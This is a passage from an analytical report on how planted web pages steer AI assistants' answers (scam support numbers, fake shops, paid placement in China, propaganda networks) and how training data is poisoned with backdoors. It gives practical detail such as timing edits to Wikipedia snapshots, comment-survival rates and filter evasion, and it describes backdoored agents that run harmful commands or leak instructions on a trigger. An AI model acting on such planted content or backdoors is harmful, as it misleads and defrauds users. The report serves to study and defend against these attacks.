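Like the $14 purchase, these successes show that planting can work but not how often. Suppose that 100 people each plant a page and each has a 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{100}\approx 87\%.$$

If only people who succeed publish their results, a method that fails 98% of the time will appear to work every time. The success rate on empty subjects is much higher than 2%, but readers know that only because Guerra and colleagues and Liu and colleagues counted their failures. Notopoulos's failure is public mainly because she was making fun of a famous success. Even a published success may depend on how the question was worded or which of several answers the author chose to show.

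The marketers also have something to sell. Makosiewicz's article recommends Ahrefs's tool for tracking what AI systems tell people about a brand, SE Ranking sells search-tracking software, and Search Engine Land belongs to Semrush, which competes with both. All of them benefit if companies believe that AI answers are easy to manipulate, whether those companies want to prevent it or do it themselves. This incentive may well affect which tests marketers run and how they write the headlines, but it is no reason to think that anyone faked a result, and Makosiewicz did publish ChatGPT's good scores. Hitches is a partial exception, since he tells clients that appearing in an AI answer means very little by itself and judges AI search by the sales it brings in.

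## Manipulation found in use

Scammers, marketers, political operators and pranksters have published text that turned up in AI answers. These cases are harder to assess than experiments because investigators usually find either a large set of suspicious pages or a handful of bad answers, and can rarely say how many answers drew on those pages. They also have to guess whether the writer was targeting assistants or ordinary search engines, since the same page can work on both.

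### Fake customer-service numbers

In September 2026, the Israeli security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz reported a fraud they call Dark Sourcery. Scammers post false contact details for airlines, travel sites and banks, and ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews sometimes present these details as the companies' own. Customers who call reach a convincing call centre that overcharges them or asks for their card details. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), thousands of new posts appear every day on government, university and social media sites. The posts include PDFs, reviews and fake support pages (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские эксперты*, 2026).

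The researchers' system detected attacks on 374 brands, whether or not those attacks led an assistant to give a wrong answer. Scammers may have posted a phone number for an airline hundreds of times without any assistant repeating it.

The scammers clearly intend to defraud people, but it's less clear how far they are deliberately targeting assistants. Lasker's team thinks they are, because the posts use GEO techniques and disguise the phone numbers so that filters miss them but AI systems can still read them. Moinul Khan, chief executive of the security company Aurascape, also says that scammers who once bought search ads now target the systems that write the answers.

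Some of this fraud is older than the assistants, though. In *Dial F for Fraud*, Graphika, which analyses online manipulation, describes an AI Overview that gave Apple Pay users a scam number as a key contact. The number came from PDFs that scammers had planted on 14 websites they had probably hacked, including local government and university sites. Graphika has tracked the same number in nearly identical scams since at least November 2016, years before AI Overviews existed, so at least at first, the scammers must have been targeting people using ordinary search.

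A page's design may not show whether scammers made it for assistants or for ordinary search. The security company CYJAX found more than 154 web addresses posing as support pages for 14 airlines, all on a free hosting service and all without visual formatting. CYJAX thinks the scammers probably left out the formatting to help search engines' crawlers, which would help the pages appear in Google's ordinary results as much as in an assistant's answers.

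Other fakes have no obvious connection with search. A ProPublica reporter looked up an award that an energy-storage company claimed to have won, and an AI Overview listed the company as a notable recent recipient. The company is registered, but everything on its website appears to be fictional. Whoever wrote the site may have wanted to impress investors or job applicants without thinking about AI Overviews.

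Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes a traveller named Rivlin who called a number from an AI Overview to book a shuttle for a Royal Caribbean cruise, and gave his card details before he spotted the fraud. But a wrong number doesn't always come from a scammer. According to Android Authority, one AI Overview sent a company's customers to a different business.

Lasker's team reported its findings to Google and OpenAI. Globes writes that Google called misleading AI answers "out of scope" for its vulnerability reward programme, and that OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible". Answers vary from one run to the next, but a scam number that appears only occasionally can still reach many people. If ChatGPT gave the number in 2% of its answers to a question, one in 50 people who asked once would get it, but someone who tried to reproduce it by asking 20 times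 would have a 67% chance of never seeing it.

### How often assistants link to harmful sites

Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands. It collected 6,795 answers in two rounds in September 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that about 9% of the answers contained a risky site. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini.

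These rates include answers that warned the user. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% gave the link without a warning, and 9% advised against it. So about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site. ChatGPT warned users most often, in 24% of its answers with links to risky sites.

Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that the questions covered the best places to buy a brand, its regional websites and whether it ships abroad. Questions about regional sites and foreign delivery did worst, at 16%. Some answers named regional shops for brands that have none, and Perplexity called an unrelated site the official Stüssy store and vouched for its goods. Risky sites were about twice as common for small brands as for well-known ones, as one would expect if scammers do better where genuine pages are scarce.

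Podqi also counted abandoned domains as risky, because a scammer could take one over later. Nobody has planted anything on those sites, so part of the 9% isn't manipulation. But Landymore reports that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found ChatGPT recommending sites that clone well-known brands' defunct websites and steal banking details.

The security company Netcraft found a much lower rate when it asked four assistants how to reach online accounts at some of the world's largest banks and retailers (*Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, 2026). Malicious links appeared in 1.7% of 2,905 answers and made up 0.28% of the 20,706 links. The first link in one Copilot answer led to a fake Wells Fargo login page.

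In 2025, Netcraft found that brands didn't control 34% of the sites that assistants gave as theirs. Most of those were unclaimed or parked addresses that the models had made up, whereas the 2026 links led to live sites run by attackers. Netcraft takes this change as a sign that scammers are exploiting generative engine optimisation (GEO). But web browsing could also explain it, because the 2025 assistants weren't browsing, and an assistant that does will sometimes return an ordinary phishing page that nobody optimised for it.

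The highest rate comes from a study that drew its search terms from harmful sites. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, took 100 sites from lists of online threats and had GPT-4o pick five keywords from each. They entered the keywords into seven AI search products, which cited a harmful site in 34% of their answers. Leaving out answers that carried a warning or identified the genuine site lowers this to 24%.

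| Test | What the testers asked about | What they counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podqi, September 2026 | Where to buy 151 brands | Impostors, suspected counterfeit sellers and abandoned domains | 9% |
| Netcraft, June 2026 | Logging in to large banks and retailers | Links to live malicious sites | 1.7% |
| Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025 | Keywords from 100 known harmful sites | Harmful sites in the answer, with or without a warning | 34% |

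The 34% figure is far above an ordinary user's risk, because a search for the words on a scam page is likely to return a scam page. The category also included piracy, gambling and adult sites. But Luo, Peng and colleagues left out pages that hackers had added to harmless websites, as in the Apple Pay case, and those may be harder for assistants to recognise.

They conclude that natural questions generally produce safer answers than keywords. With natural questions, ChatGPT's answers citing a harmful site without a warning fell from 12 in 100 to 5. But the total across all seven products fell only from 169 to 165 out of 700, because Grok, Kimi and Doubao did worse.

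None of the three tests established why the harmful sites existed. Their results estimate the danger to users but don't show how often attackers succeed. In one case from November 2024, a developer lost about $2,500 after code from ChatGPT's search led him to a fake website for the cryptocurrency Solana.

Luo, Peng and colleagues also tested whether a copy of a website could displace the original. They built a website for an invented species database and, about three weeks later, a copy that altered some facts and claimed to be the only official source. All eight models on Perplexity identified the copy as official and warned against the original. The models all used Perplexity's search, so this is closer to one success than eight. An established organization such as a bank may also be harder to impersonate, because years of coverage identify its real website.

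### Paid placement in China

The clearest evidence that people deliberately target assistants comes from sellers who told undercover reporters that they do. On March 15, 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV aired an investigation, in its annual consumer-rights programme, of GEO companies that fill the web with articles praising their clients' products. One manager claimed more than 200 clients in the company's first year. Prices ran from 299 yuan (about $40) for a basic package to 6,600 yuan (about $900) for a one-year contract that promised a place among an assistant's top three recommendations. Even the basic package cost more than the $14 purchase in the Fudan field experiment.

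For the programme, an industry insider bought GEO software for 39.9 yuan (about $5) and invented a smart wristband with impossible features, such as a battery as long-lasting as a black hole. The software wrote more than ten articles, including fake reviews and rankings, and posted them from existing accounts. Two hours later, a major Chinese assistant repeated the invented features when asked about the wristband by name. Over three days the insider published 11 articles, and two major assistants then featured the wristband when asked to recommend a health band.

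The recommendations are the more valuable result for a seller, and the fictional brand in Search Engine Land's test rarely got them. Many pages also cover real wristbands, so the assistants had alternatives. But television producers have good reason to show only what worked, and the $5 excludes the cost of the accounts.

The next day, a user of the video site Bilibili repeated the trick with a different invented product. Assistants now describe the wristband as a fake, most likely because their searches return news about the broadcast, as happened with the BBC's hot-dog contest. Searches for an invented product that never appeared on television wouldn't return such a correction.

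The sellers' own claims are the only evidence of how many real products they have promoted this way. The software's operator said merchants also use it to plant negative stories about competitors. These stories could be harder to notice than praise because they need not mention the company that benefits.

### Promotional posts on Reddit's health forums

404 Media reports that companies such as RedRover openly offer to place brands on Reddit to change AI answers. Reddit's r/biohackers forum banned discussion of peptides, which some members take for weight loss or fitness, because sellers' posts had overwhelmed the forum.

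One of the forum's moderators described a typical case. Someone posing as an ordinary user posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses and asked for advice about cholesterol. Once others had replied, the poster added a link to the app. The moderator believes the app's makers wrote the post and used bots to stage some of the comments.

The late edit resembles the additions to Reddit threads in the Cornell experiment. A moderator who checked the thread early would have seen no advertisement. The moderator did eventually delete it, and there is no evidence that it reached an AI answer. The poster may only have wanted the forum's readers to install the app.

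The ban also stops honest users from discussing peptides, which could leave assistants with fewer independent opinions to weigh against the sellers' own websites.

### Fake local news and a fake think tank

In October 2026, the Israeli security company VisionHeight described networks of fake local news sites about American elections. According to Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, the networks cover at least 14 states, usually with five or six sites in each, and have 460 pages in all. Sites in the same state cite one another. Their pages repeat hundreds of times, with small changes, that a particular candidate is the stronger choice on an issue such as housing or tax.

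Few voters would read such text for long. The sites' settings also specifically allow major American AI companies to crawl them, which many real news sites do not. Together, these facts are better evidence of an attempt to influence assistants than investigators have for most of the scam numbers.

There is much less evidence that the sites had an effect. VisionHeight confirmed that Perplexity had cited one of them as its first source for an answer. VisionHeight hasn't named anyone behind the sites, and Nitsan Daniel, one of its founders, is less concerned with who runs them than with how easily others could copy them. Local races seem a good target, since few other pages may cover a minor candidate's housing policy.

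Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank with a website full of pro-Israel material. The site published a hundred reports in nine days, totalling more than half a million words. An advertising firm created it and received nearly $1 million from the Israeli government through subcontracts, according to Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank. *The Guardian* called the site an effort to prime chatbots.

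If the whole payment had gone on the reports, each would have cost nearly $10,000. The payment probably covered other work too, but a government can spend far more on planting content than appears necessary from the experiments. The number of articles alone is also weak evidence of influence, since extra articles brought diminishing returns in the Fudan field experiment.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

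The longest-running argument about propaganda in AI answers concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It publishes millions of articles a year but has few human readers. From this, some researchers infer that its operators flood the web so that AI models will absorb their claims. The inference is plausible but circumstantial, because an automated network costs little to run and its operators might also publish in bulk to rank in ordinary search or to impress their funders.

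NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a leading question and as a request that a propagandist might make. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of the 450 answers, and 56 answers (12%) linked to the network's articles.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower figures. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, usually marking the claim as disputed. The references clustered on narrow subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered, so the researchers attribute them to data voids and see little evidence that anyone has successfully groomed the models.

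The studies' findings differ less than their headline figures do. NewsGuard's 33% includes any repetition of a false claim, wherever the chatbot found it, and a third of its prompts imitated someone who wanted propaganda. The rates for links are closer, at 12% and 8%. One study used only 15 claims and the other only 13 questions, so one or two topics could account for that gap.

A data void and deliberate planting can also occur together. A network that publishes on everything will eventually be the main source on some obscure subject, and assistants will then cite it whether or not its operators planned that. Guerra and colleagues exploited the same weakness on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues' finding is good evidence against the idea that the network has changed what chatbots say about Russia in general, but it can't show what the operators intended.

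Asking the same questions with web search off would help to settle where the chatbots get the claims. If the chatbots stopped repeating them, the source would be live pages. If they continued, training data would be the more likely source, and blocking the network's sites from search would do little good.

### A prank about President Trump

Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai post false stories for AI companies to collect. The group started in January 2026 and has 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). In June, people who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether Donald Trump was dead got an AI summary saying he had died of rabies.

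One of the posts this answer drew on blamed a bite from Vice President JD Vance, who had supposedly died two days earlier at the age of 205. The summary left out these details, which would have shown any reader that the story was a joke.

The group succeeded even though Trump gets heavy news coverage. News organisations don't regularly report that a president is still alive, so a search about his death from rabies may have found little besides the group's posts. DuckDuckGo appears to have corrected the answer. Nobody has established how many people saw the false answer or how many posts it took to produce it.

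### What search companies, sites and courts have done

In May 2026, after the BBC's article about hot dogs, Google extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers (Ticong, 2026, *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*). Google can now cite these policies when it penalises a site for such an attempt, but it still has to recognise the planted page.

Google has also told *The Washington Post* that it acted against some scam numbers. A user who reported a false British Airways number said within three months that Google's answer was fixed, according to Android Authority. Such corrections deal with one number at a time, and Lasker's team found that assistants keep drawing on archived copies after a site deletes the original post.

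Reddit says it now uses language models to find coordinated fake accounts. It also says recent changes block 23 million views of spam a day and have reduced users' exposure to spam by 20%. Reddit's figures measure what people see on the site. An assistant's exposure may not have fallen by the same amount, because it may retrieve old threads that hardly anyone opens. Reddit has also said it will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them.

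Reddit has taken no action against r/poisonai, on the grounds that the group is clearly satire and wouldn't mislead people. That rule is reasonable for people reading the group itself, but DuckDuckGo's summary repeated the joke to people who never saw the group's name.

Courts may put more pressure on search companies than spam rules do. 404 Media notes that a German court has ruled that Google can be liable for what its AI Overviews show. A company that is liable for a false summary has less reason to treat the error as the website's responsibility.

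Podqi's two September rounds are the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement. The share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second. However, Podqi wasn't testing a particular fix, and some of the drop could have come from search results changing over a few weeks rather than from anything the AI companies did. According to Antipov, Google and OpenAI told reporters that they keep improving accuracy and protection against deceptive sites, and Perplexity pointed to its results in independent tests.

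## Planting text in training data

Members of r/poisonai post false stories so that AI companies will train models on them, and some researchers think the Pravda network publishes for the same purpose. Text in the training data can affect answers even when an assistant doesn't search. In experiments, about 250 planted documents gave a model a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase sets off. Making a model favour a brand when ordinary users ask about it seems to take far more text. In the most detailed study, most of that effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

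### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Early research on poisoned training data mostly assumed that an attacker could get material into a dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways to do this.

The first attack works on image datasets. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with captions, so anyone training a model on it has to download the pictures from those addresses. Some of the domains have expired since LAION compiled the list, and a person who buys one can put a different picture at the old address. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, or about 41,000 pictures, for $60 a year, and at least 0.05% for $1,000.

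Carlini and colleagues bought some expired domains listed in ten such datasets and returned error messages instead of pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. On their own computers, they trained an image model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 of its pictures, or 0.00025%. The model put a chosen picture in the category they wanted 60% of the time. They looked for signs that anyone had already used this attack and found none.

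The second way uses Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on downloaded snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia produces twice a month. If the snapshot software copies an article while it contains a false sentence, the sentence stays in that snapshot even after an editor removes it from the live site. The software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so the researchers could predict when it would reach each one, usually to within about half an hour.

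The attacker has to edit before the software arrives, but not so early that an editor gets there first. Suppose the attacker edits each article $i$ at time $\hat t_i + a$, where $\hat t_i$ is the predicted copying time and $a$ is an adjustment. The share of edits that end up in the snapshot is then

$$A(a)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\big(1-p_i(a)\big)\cdot\mathbb{I}\big[\hat t_i+a\le t_i\big].$$

Here $D$ is the set of articles, $t_i$ is the time the software actually copies article $i$, and $p_i(a)$ is the chance that an editor undoes the change before then. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the edit comes before the copying and 0 otherwise. With the best choice of $a$, the share was 6.5% for English Wikipedia. The researchers used pessimistic estimates of the copying times, which helps explain why the share seems low when about a third of the edits that editors undo stay up for more than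 an hour. Across Wikipedias in other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

Zou and colleagues cite this 6.5% figure in defence of PoisonedRAG. It describes only timing and doesn't mean that one person could rewrite 6.5% of Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues expect that bans and limits on editing speed would prevent that. But those limits hardly affect an attacker targeting a single article, who can also try again at the next snapshot.

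Since 2023, six of the image datasets have added hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal whether a picture has changed, but three datasets released after the warning came without them. Buying expired domains also matters less for text. Developers get much of their text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that stores copies of the pages themselves, so buying a domain later doesn't alter the copies it already holds. Common Crawl has more than 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).

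### Why 250 documents can be enough for a backdoor

Researchers used to measure planted text as a share of the training data, which made attacks on large models look impractical. If an attack needs 0.1% of the data, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to affect a model trained on 260 billion. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, regardless of the amount of training data, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

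Researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and in separate runs trained the two smallest on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the text. Each planted document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random gibberish. A model that learned this pattern would have a backdoor, meaning that it would write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

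The researchers counted the attack as a success if perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents weren't enough. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest model learned the backdoor as well as the smallest, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

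Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples. Another likely reason is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger. Adding more of it doesn't teach the model what follows the trigger, so it doesn't contradict the planted documents. PoisonedRAG worked in collections of millions of texts for a similar reason, since the other texts were about other subjects.

In a second experiment, the trigger made a backdoored 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, but further training on clean data slowly reduced how often it did so. The minimum number of poisoned examples also varies by setting. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tested whether poisoned examples could teach models to answer a user named Michael in German during fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned this from 500 poisoned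 examples but not from 400. The minimum also appeared to depend on the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment, and the attack failed completely with smaller batches. An attacker on the open web wouldn't know which batch size a developer uses.

In the 250-document experiment, the documents made models produce gibberish only when a user typed the trigger. The experiment didn't test whether planted documents can change answers to ordinary questions, which a company would have to do to get chatbots to recommend its products.

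### The chance that a planted comment survives

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at a route open to almost anyone, the comment sections under blog posts and articles. Software can post comments automatically on thousands of sites. The researchers didn't post on real sites. Instead, they estimated the chance that a planted comment would reach a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

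$$P(\text{included})=P(\text{page has comments})\times P(\text{comment extracted})\times P(\text{page passes filters}).$$

Each probability after the first applies only to pages that passed the previous step. To estimate the first, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a 2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced existing comments with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran software that developers use to extract readable text from a page's code. The planted text remained in the output 71.9% of the time. Finally, they applied the filters that the developers of Dolma 3, a public training collection, had used on their data, and 5.5% of the pages passed.

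The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction rounds its estimate to 0.15%. An attacker who wants 250 surviving documents would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages. This is where the pages drop out:

| Step | Share that gets through | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker tries a page | | 186,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,320 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 4,550 |
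| Page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 1,310 |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 530 |
| Page passes a quality classifier | 47.1% | 250 |

The attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, because software can skip pages that have nowhere to put one. The language filters remove 60% of the pages that reach them, probably because so much of the web isn't in English. An attacker who posted only on English pages might need about 2,600 comments, if those pages passed the other steps as often as the rest.

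The wording of the comment made little difference. Pages passed the filters 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, telling it which ones had survived, but the survival rate didn't improve significantly. The filters judge whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page it appears on.

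The calculation leaves out several obstacles, such as pages that have comments but don't let strangers add them. In a separate, larger count, only 23% of pages with comments accepted them without an account. If that share applied here, an attacker without accounts would have to try about 820,000 pages to find enough places to post.

Spam filters and moderators would also remove many comments. The researchers confirmed that automated posting worked, but only on their own copy of WordPress, set to allow anonymous comments. The crawler must also return to the page while the comment is up. The calculation assumes that it does, because the test pages came from a finished crawl. For example, if moderation removed 90% of the comments and the next crawl covered half of the pages, the attacker would need about 126,000 comments instead of 6,300.

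Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. To reach 0.13%, though, an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl. A month's crawl has 3 billion pages, so that means about 100 million comments.

### Why advertisements don't work

Ad networks place advertisements on thousands of websites without each owner's approval, but the text of those advertisements doesn't seem to reach Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because a browser fetches the advertisement only when someone opens the page, and Common Crawl saves the page's code without running it.

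Some crawlers run the code that fills ad slots, so the researchers revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that works like a browser. Most of the slots filled, but 76% of the ad units were frames from other websites, and browsers keep the contents of such frames separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% had text in the page itself, but that text was either stray code or Google's suggestions of topics to explore, and none of it came from an advertiser.

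The test excluded sponsored articles because the publisher approves them and an attacker couldn't place them in bulk. A sponsored article is ordinary page text, so it would probably survive extraction much better than a banner.

### What planted comparisons did to the models

To see whether such text changes a model, Graf and colleagues wrote short comparisons that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. They trained models of five sizes from scratch on data that included these comparisons, then used clean examples to train them to follow instructions. This second stage, called instruction tuning, helps turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant.

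The test used new comparisons and checked whether the model found the sentence favouring the planted brand more probable than the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to that preference, averaged over three pairs of brands:

| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% planted | Base model, 0.1% planted | After instruction tuning, 0.001% | After instruction tuning, 0.1% |
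|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

In the largest base model, planted text that made up 0.001% of the training data raised the preference from 52.5% to 63.7%. After instruction tuning, the difference was 2.3 points, and a hundred times as much planted text raised it only to 2.6. These differences may be noise, because the test had 20 comparisons for each pair of brands and clean models of different sizes varied by about five points.

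The comparisons in the table also came with labels marking a user's question and an assistant's reply, which a filter could easily spot. Without labels, as in a normal comment, the effect in the largest model after instruction tuning was −0.3 points. The planted comments clearly changed what the base models learned, but there is little sign that users of the larger instruction-tuned models would have noticed. Even a shift in the probability of a sentence wouldn't necessarily change which brand an assistant recommends.

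A rate of 0.001% sounds tiny, but it takes a lot of comments. The 1.3-billion-parameter model read about 40 tokens per parameter, or 52 billion in all. If a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens long, the number of comments in the training data was

$$\frac{52{,}000{,}000{,}000\times 0.00001}{50}=10{,}400.$$

At a survival rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 7.7 million pages and post about 263,000 comments to get 10,400 comments into the training data. That is roughly 40 times as many pages and comments as the attacker would need if 250 documents were enough. The effect also mostly vanished after instruction tuning.

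Comments are also much shorter than the documents that Souly and colleagues used, which averaged 1,680 tokens. Their 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, not far below the 520,000 here. Planting their backdoor through comments would take about 8,400 surviving comments and more than 6 million attempted pages if success depends on the total amount of text, but 250 comments might be enough if it depends on the number of documents. Neither study tested a backdoor in comments this short, so the estimate of 190,000 pages is best treated as optimistic for an attacker.

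It's also unclear how the number of comments an attacker needs grows with the size of the model. The brand results fit a fixed number better than a fixed share of the training data. By the same arithmetic, about 5,200 comments moved the smallest base model by 9.5 points, and about 5,700 moved the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points, even though they made up only a tenth as large a share of its data. If the share is what matters, planting enough comments to influence large models would be wildly impractical. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* puts the largest training sets at about 20 trillion tokens. To reach 0.001% of that, the attacker would need 4 million surviving comments and would have to try about 3 billion pages, as many as Common Crawl adds in a slow month.

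All the brands in the experiment were well known, so the models had plenty of other text about them. The experiment didn't include an invented product, which would have no other text about it. A model might learn a claim about such a product from fewer comments, as happens with data voids in live search.

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. This could change which attacks are practical. When Graf and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, 65.3% of the brand claims survived, but only 1.2% of the gibberish did. Rephrasing would therefore probably defeat the gibberish attack, which needs 250 documents, but leave most of the brand claims, which need thousands of comments.

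### Which effects last through later training

The brand test follows a design from Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted, and then put the models through instruction tuning and a further stage that teaches them to prefer helpful and safe answers. They tried to plant four behaviours, each in separate models:

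- *Gibberish*: the model writes nonsense after a trigger.
- *Leaking*: after a trigger, the model repeats the instructions or private text it has received.
- *Harmful compliance*: after a trigger, the model obeys requests it would normally refuse.
- *Changed beliefs*: the model prefers one product over another, or one false fact over a true one, without any trigger.

Every planted behaviour except compliance with harmful requests survived the later training. The poisoned models wrote gibberish on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. The researchers tested only this behaviour with less planted text, and it persisted when that text made up 0.001% of the data. The evidence for planting false beliefs is at 0.1%, although people sometimes cite the lower rate for those too.

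Changing a model's beliefs is the attack most like the planted content elsewhere in this report, since it could affect anyone who asks. The researchers used 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. On new questions, the finished models still leaned towards the planted answer. The attack worked better than it did for Graf and colleagues, who used the same rate and similar conversation-style text. The two teams' instruction data differed, which may explain the gap, but so did their models, so the disagreement is unresolved.

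The planted text in this experiment came to 100 million tokens, or 2 million comments of 50 tokens each. At the survival rate above, the attacker would have to try about 1.5 billion pages. Zhang, Rando and colleagues argue that 0.1% is practical because an attacker could change 6.5% of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the data for an earlier OLMo model. Multiplying those shares gives nearly 0.3%. But the attacker would have to edit articles on a scale that Wikipedia would almost certainly block. The argument is even weaker for newer training sets. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents, so the same multiplication gives about 0.004%. The 4.3% is a share of tokens and the 0.067% a share of documents, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

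A follow-up from October 2026 tested whether a backdoor can affect what an agent does as well as what it says. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted documents linked a trigger to a harmful command. With 0.1% of the data planted, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string. The agents never issued the harmful command on an ordinary set of test commands.

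The researchers also tested the rare string with less planted text. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries. With 20 times as much text, the figure was 0.8%, so the results at this level, each from a single training run, are mostly noise. The backdoor didn't disappear, but it was much less reliable than the one Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents, which made models produce gibberish. The number of documents an attacker needs evidently depends on what the model is supposed to learn and how much training follows.

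Documents that described the link in ordinary prose produced the 92.7%, while example dialogues produced only 3.2%. The backdoor also grew stronger with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest agent. With planted brand preferences, by contrast, instruction tuning removed more of the effect from larger models. Nobody has tested both kinds of attack on the same models, so it's unclear which trend would hold for the much larger models that companies sell.

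### Planted text that has reached real collections

People who object to AI companies' use of their work have built tools that feed bad text to crawlers. Some trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, and others serve text and code with deliberate errors. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of three of these tools. They found 564 different documents in Common Crawl, from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. One page from a crawler trap had also reached FineWeb, a filtered collection that developers use for training.

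The 564 documents are more than twice the 250 in the backdoor experiment, but they are in the raw archive and wouldn't all train a model on the same trigger. Still, they show that this route doesn't depend on comment sections. The people who run the tools put the documents on their own websites, where no moderator can remove them, and Common Crawl collected them.

Filters may not stop much planted text. In code produced by the tool Poison Fountain, 66.5% of samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. A public filter for training code accepted 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of real code. A small punctuation change raised the share of text from the crawler traps that passed filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. These filters check whether a document looks like good writing or code, but not whether it is true.

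If developers know about a campaign, they can exclude its own websites more easily than its comments on other people's sites, which blocking the campaign's domains would not remove. The Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The model's developers removed the network's domains from their training data. Even if Common Crawl had collected every article, they would have made up about 0.01% of the 36 billion or more pages it adds in a year. That is ten times the lowest rate in the brand experiment, but the network's articles cover many subjects, and an attacker would need that much text on a single subject.

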